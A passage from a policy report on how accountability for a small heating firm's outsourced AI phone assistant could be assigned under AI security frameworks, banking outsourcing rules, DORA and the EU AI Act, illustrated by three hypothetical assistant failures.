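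The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security standards, takes a more detailed approach. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix, released in June 2026, lists 247 safeguards, which the CSA calls control objectives, in 18 domains (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, CSA, 2026). The matrix distributes them among five roles: the model provider, the cloud service provider, the "orchestrated service provider", the application provider and the AI customer. *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026) considers the accompanying assessment and audit material at least as important as the number of controls.

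The heating firm is clearly an AI customer, but it is less clear how many of the 247 controls it is responsible for. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a review of the previous version, describes a column showing which role or roles own each control. Neither Bregkou nor Virtualization Review gives a total for the customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) offers customers guidance on all 247 controls across 18 domains, which suggests a lot of reading for a heating engineer, although guidance on a control does not make the customer its owner.

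One audit control calls for an independent assessment at least once a year. Under the implementation guidelines, customers should get the supplier's audit report, look for gaps that matter to them and raise any concerns. An owner could do that in an afternoon, perhaps with help. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* expects customers to conduct or commission independent audits of their own AI use, and not to rely solely on the supplier's. An outside audit could easily cost more than a £6,000-a-year service.

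The matrix is probably more useful to the heating firm as a set of questions for the supplier. It comes with a 320-question assessment that a supplier could fill in once and show to every client. The CSA also runs a public registry where companies can post their self-assessments, with a higher level that requires an outside audit. A client with no technical staff could at least ask whether the supplier is listed there, though it would still need to ask about gas calls separately.

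In the same month, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published a companion model for AI agents that is stricter about accountability. The *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces an "Agent Owner" with "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". Non-delegable responsibility stays with a party even when it pays someone else to do the work. The CSA also applies this to chains of agents, so an owner would remain accountable when its agent passes a task to another.

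In a bundled service, either the heating firm or the supplier could plausibly be the owner. The assistant speaks in the heating firm's name and serves its customers, but the supplier writes the assistant's instructions and can change it overnight. The CSA's and CoSAI's models roughly agree if the supplier is the owner, but they conflict if the heating firm is, because CoSAI's model moves accountability away from the customer as an agent becomes more independent. A client should therefore settle who the owner is first, preferably in the contract.

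The consultants Minard and Mellendorf (2026) argue in *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* that AI touches too many parts of a company for one function to own the risk, and that only distributed accountability works. Their objection applies less to CoSAI, which wants one owner per activity, than to the idea of an agent owner who answers for everything. It is also weaker in a firm of twelve people, where one person may well sign the contract, read the complaints and pay the bills.

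### Who would fill the posts?

CoSAI's framework relies on a large staff. Its implementation plan calls for a governance committee with six posts, equal to half the heating firm's staff: an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers.

CoSAI also gives an example of who might step in when an agent misbehaves. "AI Ops" staff redirect it when it approaches a boundary, and senior AI Ops staff pause it after a policy breach. An incident commander halts it within ten seconds of a safety violation. A chief information security officer or another executive can order an emergency shutdown. The heating firm has none of these staff, so the owner would have to fill every role. AWS similarly assumes in its AI security framework that a firm has a security chief, whom it wants directly involved in choosing the model. At the heating firm, the supplier chooses the model.

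Some of the underlying jobs do suit people already at the firm. The owner can decide which calls must reach a human and learn how to switch the assistant off. Whoever updates the website can check it for old offers and misleading opening hours. A senior engineer knows better than the supplier which symptoms mean danger.

However, nobody at the firm can intervene within ten seconds, because no one is listening when a caller mentions gas at eight in the evening. Only software can interrupt the conversation in time, and only the supplier can install it. CoSAI's division of work fits this fairly well, because developers build the means of intervention and organisations set the policy for using it.

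For agents at L4 and above, CoSAI also expects tests of the off switch every month or after each deployment. The owner could run a simple test by switching the assistant off, ringing the firm's number and seeing who answers. Testing after each deployment is harder because the supplier would have to tell the client about each change. Chuvala recommends that companies get the model developer to promise such notice, and the heating firm would need the same promise from its supplier.

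### Who writes the frameworks, and what they leave out

The frameworks are voluntary, and companies that sell AI or cloud services wrote much of them. AWS and Microsoft each decided how to divide responsibility between themselves and their customers. CoSAI (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among its contributors, and people from Google and Amazon reviewed it. Vendor involvement does not make the divisions wrong, and CoSAI's autonomy scale, for example, moves accountability towards the companies that build agents. But small clients had no obvious representative, which may explain the six-person committee.

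A supplier can also add to the customer's responsibilities after the customer has signed up. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* criticizes AWS for introducing, without warning, a setting that lets Anthropic keep a customer's prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Securosis accepts that customers are responsible for their configuration, but objects that they had a new setting to guard before their security teams had heard of it. The heating firm was in much the same position when the supplier's update began ranking job applicants.

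A bigger limitation is what the frameworks cover. AWS and Microsoft designed their divisions of responsibility for security, and an assistant that tells a caller to wait until morning may still be secure. CoSAI's framework excludes safety, fairness, bias detection, misinformation and hallucinations, which together cover most versions of all three failures. Yet CoSAI justifies the framework partly by citing chatbots that made promises their owners never intended, and its tables list bias testing as a task for model developers. The CSA goes somewhat further in its guidance, asking customers to monitor outputs for quality and fairness. For failure C, the heating firm would have to find a pattern in a handful of applications.

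The frameworks also do not entitle anyone to compensation. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to law, contracts and company policy, and acknowledges that its framework sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties. Even if the injured caller proved that the supplier was accountable under CoSAI's framework for the missing gas rule, that alone would not give the caller a claim.

### The case for naming an owner anyway

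CoSAI's main argument for naming owners in advance is that problems take longer to fix when companies first have to decide who is to blame. In its example, an attacker tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model developer blames the settings, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. With owners already named, they can instead ask which layer's controls failed and who has to fix them.

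CoSAI supports this with reasoning, not measured repair times, but the reasoning plausibly explains failure A. Without a named owner, the heating firm might report the gas call to a general support address, where the report could wait behind complaints about calendar bookings. If the contract named someone at the supplier as accountable for emergency calls, that person could add the missing rule the same night. The fix might also protect the supplier's hundreds of other clients, some of whom could get a similar call before morning.

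Once a task has a named owner, the parties can write that into the contract. CoSAI wants companies to attach responsibility tables to their supplier contracts and to agree there what happens when a party fails. A firm of twelve has little power to negotiate, but before signing it could ask the supplier to complete a single page with one name beside each task: emergency calls, website content, discounts, updates and the off switch. If the supplier refused to put a name beside emergency calls, the firm would know that nobody had accepted responsibility for them. A supplier that accepted the task would have a clear duty to prevent failure A, but the £6,000 cap would still limit what it owed if it failed.

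## Banking rules on outsourcing

No law requires the heating firm's supplier to assign a named person to emergency calls. Bank regulators have long had to deal with outsourcing, and their rules are stricter. Some keep the bank responsible for work it pays another company to do, and others let officials inspect the supplier.

Small banks are the most useful comparison, because they buy technology much as the heating firm does. A community bank, which typically serves one town or region, buys its core system as a package from a much larger company. That system keeps the accounts, posts the payments and calculates the interest. The bank can't see much of how the system works and has little chance of getting it changed.

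### The bank stays responsible

In June 2023 the US Federal Reserve, the FDIC (which insures deposits) and the OCC (which supervises national banks) jointly issued the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*. Its main rule is that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to operate safely and obey the law. The bank has the same duties as if its own staff did the work, so it is responsible if its core supplier's software miscalculates interest.

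The guidance isn't binding. The duties come from the laws behind it, which cover safe banking, fair lending, deceptive practices and financial crime. But examiners, the officials who inspect banks, review how well each bank manages its suppliers. They can report weaknesses to the bank's board and count them in the bank's rating. The agencies can also take enforcement action against the bank or the supplier.

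This rule is clearest about who answers to a regulator. It leaves open who bears the cost in the end, because a bank can still recover money from its supplier if the contract allows. The agencies advise banks to consider whether any limit on the supplier's liability is proportionate to what the bank might lose. In failure A the limit was £6,000 and the loss £80,000, so a client that followed this advice would at least have seen before signing that it could lose much more than the limit.

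### From planning to termination

The agencies divide a supplier relationship into five stages. The last column of this table translates each stage for the heating firm.

| Stage | What the agencies suggest to banks | What the heating firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Work out what the service is for, how it could harm customers and whether the bank can oversee it | Decide whether a machine should answer calls about gas at all |
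| Due diligence | Look into the supplier's finances, experience, insurance, incident procedures and subcontractors | Ask whose model it is, then ring a demonstration line and report a smell of gas |
| Contract | Settle audits, complaints, liability, subcontracting and notice of significant changes | Ask for notice before each update |
| Monitoring | Review performance, complaints and changes at the supplier, and test the bank's own controls | Read transcripts and repeat the test call |
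| Termination | Plan the handover, the return of data and the cost of leaving | Keep control of the phone number and a way to answer it by hand |

The full list has dozens of factors, but a bank need not apply all of them to every supplier. It should concentrate on "critical activities", including any that could significantly affect customers. A bank would presumably examine a supplier that answers its fraud line more closely than one that maintains its office plants.

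The agencies also say that if a supplier withholds information, the bank should record what it could not find out, then look for other evidence, add its own controls or choose another supplier. If a supplier won't change its standard contract, the bank should decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and it may be able to negotiate as part of a group. This is reasonable advice for a bank with several suppliers to choose from, but it mostly just helps a bank without that choice understand the risk it is taking.

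### What community banks have to do

Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor and now its vice chair for supervision, said she could not support the 2023 guidance. She pointed out that the Federal Reserve had supplemented its earlier guidance with practical tools, according to regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third party relationships issued by agencies* (2023).

A guide for community banks followed in May 2024, with considerations and examples for each stage. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies release third-party risk management guide for community banks* (2024), a community bank may hire an outside firm to do some of the checking, but remains responsible for the quality of that checking. The same would presumably apply to a heating firm that paid an IT consultant to vet its AI supplier. The OCC (2024) told banks that using the guide is voluntary. The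 guide contains no safe harbour, so a bank that breaks the law can't defend itself by showing that it followed the guide.

The 2023 guidance still applies but may soon be replaced. On 11 September 2026 the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed new guidance, which would also be non-binding. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) concludes that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf in regulated activities. But the agencies would drop the long lists of factors for contracts and monitoring, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. The public can comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The Federal Reserve is consulting until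 the same date on a separate guide for the traditional community banks it supervises.

The proposal would also change which suppliers get the closest attention. It would remove the "critical activities" category, including its explicit reference to significant customer impacts. Banks would focus instead on relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial breach of the law or material harm to the bank's finances. That test suits a core system that might crash better than it suits a telephone assistant, because an assistant that gives one caller dangerous advice is running normally, and one injured caller may make little difference to a bank's finances. A service that counts as critical under the 2023 guidance could therefore get less attention under its replacement.

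### Rules that reach the supplier

The Bank Service Company Act, an American law from 1962, lets a federal agency examine a supplier's work for a bank as if the bank were doing that work on its own premises. This is more direct than pressing hundreds of banks to complain about a fault in a core system, which a regulator would have to do if the banks alone were responsible. A bank must also notify its regulator of such an arrangement within 30 days.

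The Act remains in force in late 2026, but its reach is uncertain. It covers tasks such as posting interest and preparing statements, and other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A core system easily fits that description. An AI receptionist might count as clerical, although Congress is very unlikely to have had one in mind. *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), a report by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other trade groups, also mentions a shortage of examiners and the difficulty of examining large technology companies under a framework built for banks. It argues that the threat of an examination could still make suppliers more cooperative, even if the agencies rarely carried one out.

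The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes much of what is advice in America a legal requirement. It covers banks, insurers and many other financial firms. Under Article 28, a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible at all times for meeting its legal obligations.

Article 30 then sets out what the contract must contain. The supplier has to help when an incident occurs, free or at a price agreed beforehand. The contract must describe the service, provide for the return of data if the supplier fails, and include rights to terminate. If the service supports a critical or important function, the client must also get performance targets, warning of developments that could materially affect the service, rights to inspect and audit, and a transition period when it leaves. A small firm therefore gets terms it could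 never have negotiated itself. However, Article 30 does not ban liability caps, so a European bank could have every compulsory term and still recover only £6,000.

DORA relaxes some rules for very small firms. A microenterprise, which has fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, does not have to write a formal strategy for its technology suppliers. It can also agree to let an independent auditor appointed by the supplier exercise its audit rights, which seems sensible for a client that wouldn't know what to inspect. The heating firm, with twelve staff, would be too big to qualify even if it were a financial firm. Certain small investment and payment firms follow simpler rules on managing technology risk. The rule of full responsibility still binds even the smallest financial firm.

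EU authorities also oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. They can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations, and they can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supplier of the heating firm's assistant would not qualify because it has only a few hundred small clients, but the cloud company whose machines it rents might.

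Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then set rules for that supplier and investigate it, while its clients keep their own responsibilities. Those rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to start.

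All three regimes aim to keep financial services running, so they would help more with a week-long outage than with one wrong answer over the phone.

### Community banks and their core suppliers

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reported in 2024 that three companies, Fiserv, Jack Henry and FIS, supplied the core systems of more than 70% of American banks. A bank that is unhappy with one of them has few alternatives, and switching requires moving every customer's account. PYMNTS's *Community Banks' Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can't Replace* (2026) describes how the risk of using a core supplier becomes a risk of depending on it when the bank lacks negotiating power.

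The evidence on bargaining power comes mostly from interested parties. At a Consumer Bankers Association roundtable of banks, technology companies and current and former regulators, participants reported that banks of all sizes, but especially smaller ones, struggled to get contract terms, test results and performance data from dominant suppliers. Nobody counted how often this happened, and the meeting's rules kept individual comments anonymous. However, the discussion was not one-sided, since two suppliers, Fiserv and the AI developer Anthropic, took part.

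Regulators appear to agree with the banks. In late 2025, the OCC asked community banks about their dealings with core suppliers. In September 2026, regulators said that these suppliers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). They issued a joint statement on community banks and core suppliers the same day they proposed new guidance.

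AI may not free small banks from this dependence. *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations* (Revell, 2026) suggests that business licences for AI could help community banks escape the limits of a handful of core vendors. But the trade groups point out that AI depends on a few cloud companies and model developers, so a bank could easily swap one powerful supplier for another. Community bank executives who rely on outside companies for AI are asking for regulatory standards, according to *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026).

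In May 2026, the four trade groups proposed that regulators stop criticising banks for failing to get information that suppliers won't sell or give to anybody. They said a bank should check how its direct supplier manages subcontractors, but should not have to supervise the subcontractors itself. They also proposed letting banks report suppliers that refuse reasonable requests, which would help the agencies choose whom to examine under the Bank Service Company Act. The groups want examiners to pay more attention to "circuit breakers", meaning ways to detect a failing service, isolate it and switch to another supplier or to manual work.

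The groups also asked the agencies to keep the 2023 guidance detailed. Banks told the roundtable that they could point a reluctant supplier to the relevant passage and say that their regulator expected an answer. Without that passage, the supplier might not answer. Four months later, the agencies proposed to remove much of the detail.

The regulators were more receptive to the groups' request for shared checks. Many banks send the same supplier roughly the same questions. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 banks each spent $5,000 a year on this, they would spend $5 million and mostly get identical documents back. The proposed guidance would recognise consortiums and standard-setting organisations, and the FDIC is working with trade groups on a body that would certify suppliers. It would probably be called the Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization (Clark Hill, *The FDIC Looks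 to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships*, 2026). The checks would be voluntary (Lucy, *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks*, 2026).

### Purchased models and the gap for generative AI

American regulators also have guidance on models, by which they mean complex statistical or financial methods that produce numerical estimates. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter on this subject. (The Coalition for Secure AI still cited the old letter in the framework it approved in May.)

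Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it is sound practice for a bank to have its own staff or outsiders validate a model it buys. The validators should understand the model's design, underlying data and performance, then keep comparing its outputs with what happens. The agencies accept that a supplier may keep its code and data secret, but they still apply the same principles.

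These principles are mostly irrelevant to a community bank with an AI receptionist. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks may still need it if they rely heavily on complex models. For banks of any size, the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's general risk management should determine the controls for such systems.

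Bankers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Rob Nichols, head of the American Bankers Association, welcomed it in the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). He argued that the older guidance predated generative AI, created uncertainty and made it harder for banks to innovate. A participant in the trade groups' roundtable thought the exclusion could weaken a bank's bargaining position with suppliers. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers now have to sort out many of the risks themselves.

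Examiners have begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have a new set of questions and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The agencies that issued the April guidance also planned at the time to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

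The OCC (2026) has since gone further and published a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of October 2026, for the AI that banks already use. Its main idea is that controls could become tighter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The same reasoning would put the heating firm's assistant under tight control because of the gas calls, even though most of its work is booking boiler services.

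### The case for strict responsibility and the case for relief

The main argument for relief is that more paperwork won't make a core system safer if the bank cannot inspect it, change it or stop using it. The trade groups add that examiners apply the guidance inconsistently and sometimes treat it as a checklist. They offer the plausible explanation that examiners rarely suffer for demanding too much paperwork but may suffer for missing a serious risk. Generative models add to the problem because suppliers can update them continuously, so even a thorough review may be out of date within three months.

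Those who favour strict rules worry that examiners will miss problems. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule that sets a higher bar for formal supervisory criticism, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies of this kind because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI. Customers also need a company they can find and claim from, as the heating firm's caller did.

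The trade groups and the agencies disagree mainly about how thoroughly banks must check their suppliers. The trade groups accept that banks remain responsible for what they outsource, and the agencies' proposal would keep that rule. Looser checking requirements would therefore help banks less than they seem to. A bank that checks its supplier less will face less criticism from examiners, but it will owe its customers just as much if the supplier fails, and it may have given up some leverage over the supplier.

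It therefore seems right to hold the client strictly responsible, provided that somebody also supervises the supplier. Without that supervision, the law puts the loss on a party that can do little to prevent it, which the economic arguments warned against. The trade groups' complaint about bargaining power is at least as strong a reason to supervise suppliers more as it is to supervise banks less.

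### If the client were a small bank

Suppose a community bank with forty staff buys the same assistant. In the banking equivalent of failure A, a customer calls one evening to say that a thief is emptying her account, and the assistant tells her to call back in the morning, by which time the money has gone.

Under American rules on electronic payments, the customer generally owes nothing for unauthorised transfers that happen after she reports the theft, and her report counts even if no employee receives it. The bank therefore bears the overnight loss and must try to recover it from the supplier.

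An examiner could then ask why the bank let a machine take fraud reports, whether anybody had tested it and what was in the contract. If the bank had planned properly, it would have routed those calls to a person. If the Bank Service Company Act covers the assistant, the regulator might also examine the supplier and find the same instruction missing at other banks. Nobody has the power to examine the supplier on behalf of heating firms. The supplier might fix the fault for every client after the first injury, but only if it chose to.

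In failure B, the assistant promises a savings rate that the bank doesn't offer. Honouring one such promise costs little, but repeated false promises could amount to a deceptive practice, which would concern the regulator as well as the customer. The 2023 guidance suggests that if the supplier handles enquiries, the contract should require it to pass on enough information for the bank to spot patterns in complaints. This would help the bank notice the problem early, whether the rate came from an old web page or the model invented it.

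Banking rules would probably not prevent Failure C. It is the hardest failure to notice and has the weakest protection, even though banking is one of the most closely supervised industries. Under the guidance, a bank may want a contract that requires notice of significant operational changes, and an update that starts ranking job applicants surely qualifies. The bank could then refuse the feature, but if it accepted, its hiring would be too small to reveal that older applicants scored lower. The model guidance recommends the right test, comparing outputs with outcomes, but it does not cover generative models and sets low expectations for small banks. An examiner may also regard hiring as a matter for employment authorities.

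### What an unregulated client could borrow

Non-delegation is the easiest rule to carry over, since it needs no new institution. A legislature or court could hold the heating firm responsible for what its assistant tells callers. But banks can usually pay, partly because regulators make them hold capital against losses, while a heating firm with £60,000 and no insurance may not be able to.

Similar requirements already apply to small firms outside banking. In *Third-Party Risk Management (TPRM)*, CSBS, the state supervisors' association, argues that the principles behind the bank guidance are equally important for other financial companies. It points to the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which requires such companies to oversee suppliers that handle customer information. The rule covers businesses as small as a local tax preparer. It relaxes some duties for firms with few customers,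 but not supplier oversight. However, the rule concerns data security, so a supplier could comply with it and still give bad advice.

Compulsory contract terms would probably help the heating firm more than any other part of the banking rules. The client would have to do almost nothing, and a supplier could write the terms once for all its clients. The most valuable would be notice before a significant update, help after an incident, access to call records and a workable way to leave. DORA's arrangement for microenterprises could also solve the audit problem, with one independent auditor reporting to all of a supplier's clients. A legislature that wanted these terms to affect who pays would have to deal with liability caps separately.

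Other parts of the system depend on people the heating firm doesn't have. Model validation needs a statistician, or the money to hire one. The agencies say monitoring requires staff with "the necessary expertise, authority, and accountability", but an owner who reads transcripts on Sunday evenings has the authority and accountability without the expertise. Detailed guidance gives banks leverage over suppliers only because banks have a supervisor. A bank can tell its supplier that an examiner will ask for the test results, but the heating firm has no examiner.

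Direct supervision of suppliers would avoid many of these problems. Financial regulators inspect banks' suppliers because a failure could spread through the banking system, but no equivalent body supervises companies that answer the telephone for plumbers. Certification might be a cheaper substitute, since one check could serve hundreds of clients. Its main weakness, as Mittal (2026) points out in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, is that no certificate can account for risks that arise only when two particular companies work together. An AI receptionist could pass every general test and still be a poor match for a heating firm whose website promises a reply the next working day.

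## The EU AI Act's duties for the firm that uses the system

The EU's AI Act covers suppliers and clients in every industry, so unlike the banking rules, it can apply to both a heating firm and the company that runs its phone assistant. Its duties for providers and deployers depend on what the system is used for. The Act bans a few uses and sets many requirements for others it classes as high-risk, including sorting job applicants. For a system that only talks to customers, it mainly requires that people know they are talking to a machine.

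The duties take effect in stages. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
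| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI (softened in July 2026) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as a safety component in a gas boiler |

In this section, we assume the heating firm is in Ireland, although its bills so far have been in pounds. The Act would cover a British firm only if somebody used its assistant's output in the EU.

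### Who is the deployer when the supplier runs everything?

Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definitions of provider and deployer, as amended. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

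If the supplier sells the heating firm's assistant under its own brand, the supplier is the provider, even though another company trained the model. The heating firm is the deployer, though this is less obvious because it controls so little of the assistant.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the best guidance on the words "under its authority". Authority means taking responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is actually used. It "does not necessarily require technical control", as long as the company decides what the system is for and how to use it. A company remains a deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf.

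On this reading, the heating firm is a deployer because it decided to put the assistant on its phone line and let it book visits. The firm could object that the Commission means contractors who work under the company's "responsibility and control", which describes a freelancer better than a supplier that can change the assistant overnight. The objection would probably fail, given what the Commission says about technical control. But the guidelines are not binding and concern transparency duties, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act's words mean.

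In the Commission's counter-example, a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI to make it. By analogy, if the heating firm had paid an answering service to take its calls, and the service had replaced its receptionists with an AI without asking, the answering service would probably be the deployer. If the service had instead offered the owner a choice between people and AI, and the owner had picked the AI because it was cheaper, the heating firm would have made the kind of decision that makes a company a deployer. A client's legal position could therefore differ between two phone lines that sound identical to callers, depending on whether it bought an AI system or only a call-answering service.

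The Act gives resellers a role, which the Coalition for Secure AI's framework does not. A telecoms company that has an assistant developed and sells it under its own name is the provider. If it instead sells another company's product under that company's brand, it is a "distributor", with lighter duties.

### The duties that already apply

Article 50 requires the provider (the supplier) of a system that talks to people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the conversation. For phone calls, the European Commission suggests an explicit spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A special tone or a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough by itself. An AI agent that makes bookings should also disclose whom it is acting for. Providers can skip the announcement where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads that exception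 narrowly and rules it out for systems that vulnerable members of the public may use.

A client can still undermine the supplier's compliance by deleting the announcement that callers are speaking to an AI. Some suppliers, including Jobber, let the client write the greeting, and an owner might remove the announcement if they think it puts customers off. The provider must make sure that callers are informed for as long as the system is in service, so a prudent supplier would prevent clients from changing or removing that sentence.

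Article 50 puts two disclosure duties on deployers, though neither will ever apply to most small firms. The first covers systems that use biometric data to infer people's emotions or sort people into categories. The second covers deep fakes and some published text. But a supplier could easily add a feature that judges from a caller's voice whether she is angry, and the heating firm might then have to tell callers that the feature is in use. If the owner has the supplier clone his voice for the greeting, that may count as a deep fake, which the firm would have to disclose.

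Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to both providers and deployers. Until July 2026 they had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For the heating firm, an hour spent listening to calls and learning that the assistant can invent a discount would be a reasonable start. The Commission must publish practical examples and help firms, particularly small and medium-sized ones.

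None of this would have prevented failure A, because an assistant can correctly announce that it is a machine and still tell the caller to wait until morning. One purpose of the announcement is to stop people relying too much on a machine, and a caller who knows she is talking to one might also ring the gas emergency number.

The Act's safety requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and booking boiler repairs is not on the list of high-risk uses. The closest item covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, which seems aimed at services such as ambulance dispatch. A system's purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions and sales material, so a supplier that advertised its assistant as a way to sort gas emergencies from routine faults would find it harder to argue that the item did not apply. Unfortunately, this gives suppliers a reason not to mention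 the assistant's most important feature.

If the assistant is not high-risk, the Act does not require the heating firm to suspend it after the injury or to tell the supplier what happened. Serious harm to a person's health counts as a "serious incident" under the Act, but deployers must report such incidents only if the system is high-risk.

The Act does even less about failure B, since it has no general rule that an assistant's promises must be true. The Commission points out that EU consumer law on misleading practices applies separately. Under that law, the heating firm would be the trader.

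### Why ranking applicants is high-risk

Failure C is the exception, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026) explains that the list, in Annex III, covers eight areas that the drafters saw as particularly susceptible to risk. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how to apply the list, which run to 167 pages according to Hogan Lovells (2026).

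Under the draft guidelines, the heating firm's ranking tool may be high-risk even though a manager decides whom to hire. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that materially influencing an employment decision can be enough. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, says the Commission's reasoning is that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight can't also exempt a system from the category.

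Listed systems are excepted if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task. For each listed purpose, the draft gives examples of systems that qualify and systems that don't (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). A tool that filed applications by date of arrival might well qualify, but one that ranked applicants by scoring their CVs almost certainly would not, because that is profiling and the exception is never available for systems that profile people.

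The provider decides whether to rely on the exception. If it does, it must write down its reasons before launch and show them to the authorities on request. The Act does not entitle the client to see them, but a client could ask, and it would be useful to learn that a supplier had no such document for a recruitment tool.

### Article 26, duty by duty

From 2 December 2027, a firm that uses a high-risk system in a listed area must comply with Article 26. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* has the amended text. The table applies Article 26 to the heating firm's ranking tool, and the last column shows how much of the firm's compliance depends on the supplier.

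| Duty | What the heating firm must do | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Use the ranking as the instructions describe | Plain instructions, with a new version after each relevant update |
| Human oversight | Put a competent, trained person in charge | Training, and a screen that shows every applicant with reasons for each score |
| Input data | Make sure the data it controls are relevant and representative enough | A list of what the ranking reads, and a way to leave things out |
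| Monitoring | Watch how the ranking works and pass on problems | Warning signs to look for |
| Suspension and reporting | Stop using a ranking that presents a risk, and report it | A switch for the ranking alone, and a contact who answers |
| Logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Copies of the logs |
| Information | Tell applicants, and any affected workers, about the system | Notice before the feature goes live, with draft wording |

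The duty to follow the instructions can be harder to meet than it sounds, because the supplier writes them and has good reason to be cautious. They might, for example, tell clients to read every application in full before looking at the score. A firm that did this would lose the time saving that made the ranking worth buying. A manager who instead interviewed only the top five would put the firm in breach and could take the blame. That would be a fairly clear case of Elish's moral crumple zone, so the owner should read the instructions before switching the feature on.

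The Act requires the person overseeing the system to have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". The heating firm's owner has the authority and could gain some of the competence through training, most obviously from the supplier, which knows how its scores work. The Act leaves the firm free to organise its own resources, so the firm could probably hire an outside recruitment adviser for this role, as long as the adviser could overrule the scores. An employee of the supplier would be a poor choice because they would be checking their own employer's product.

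The firm is responsible for input data only as far as it controls them. It writes the job advert and chooses which mailbox to connect. It doesn't control what applicants put in their CVs, although it might be able to remove dates of birth if the supplier provides a way. Other details, such as an apprenticeship in 1984, could still reveal an applicant's age.

**Monitoring.** The heating firm hires too few people to detect the bias itself. The Act seems to allow for this. Deployers must monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", while the provider must collect and review experience from everyone who uses its product. Providers of high-risk systems must also have practices for detecting and correcting bias. The amended Act lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, for this purpose under strict conditions. Age is not in that category, so a supplier could compare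 scores by age without that permission, though ordinary data protection law would still apply. Of all the rules in this report so far, these come closest to placing the duty on the party that could find failure C.

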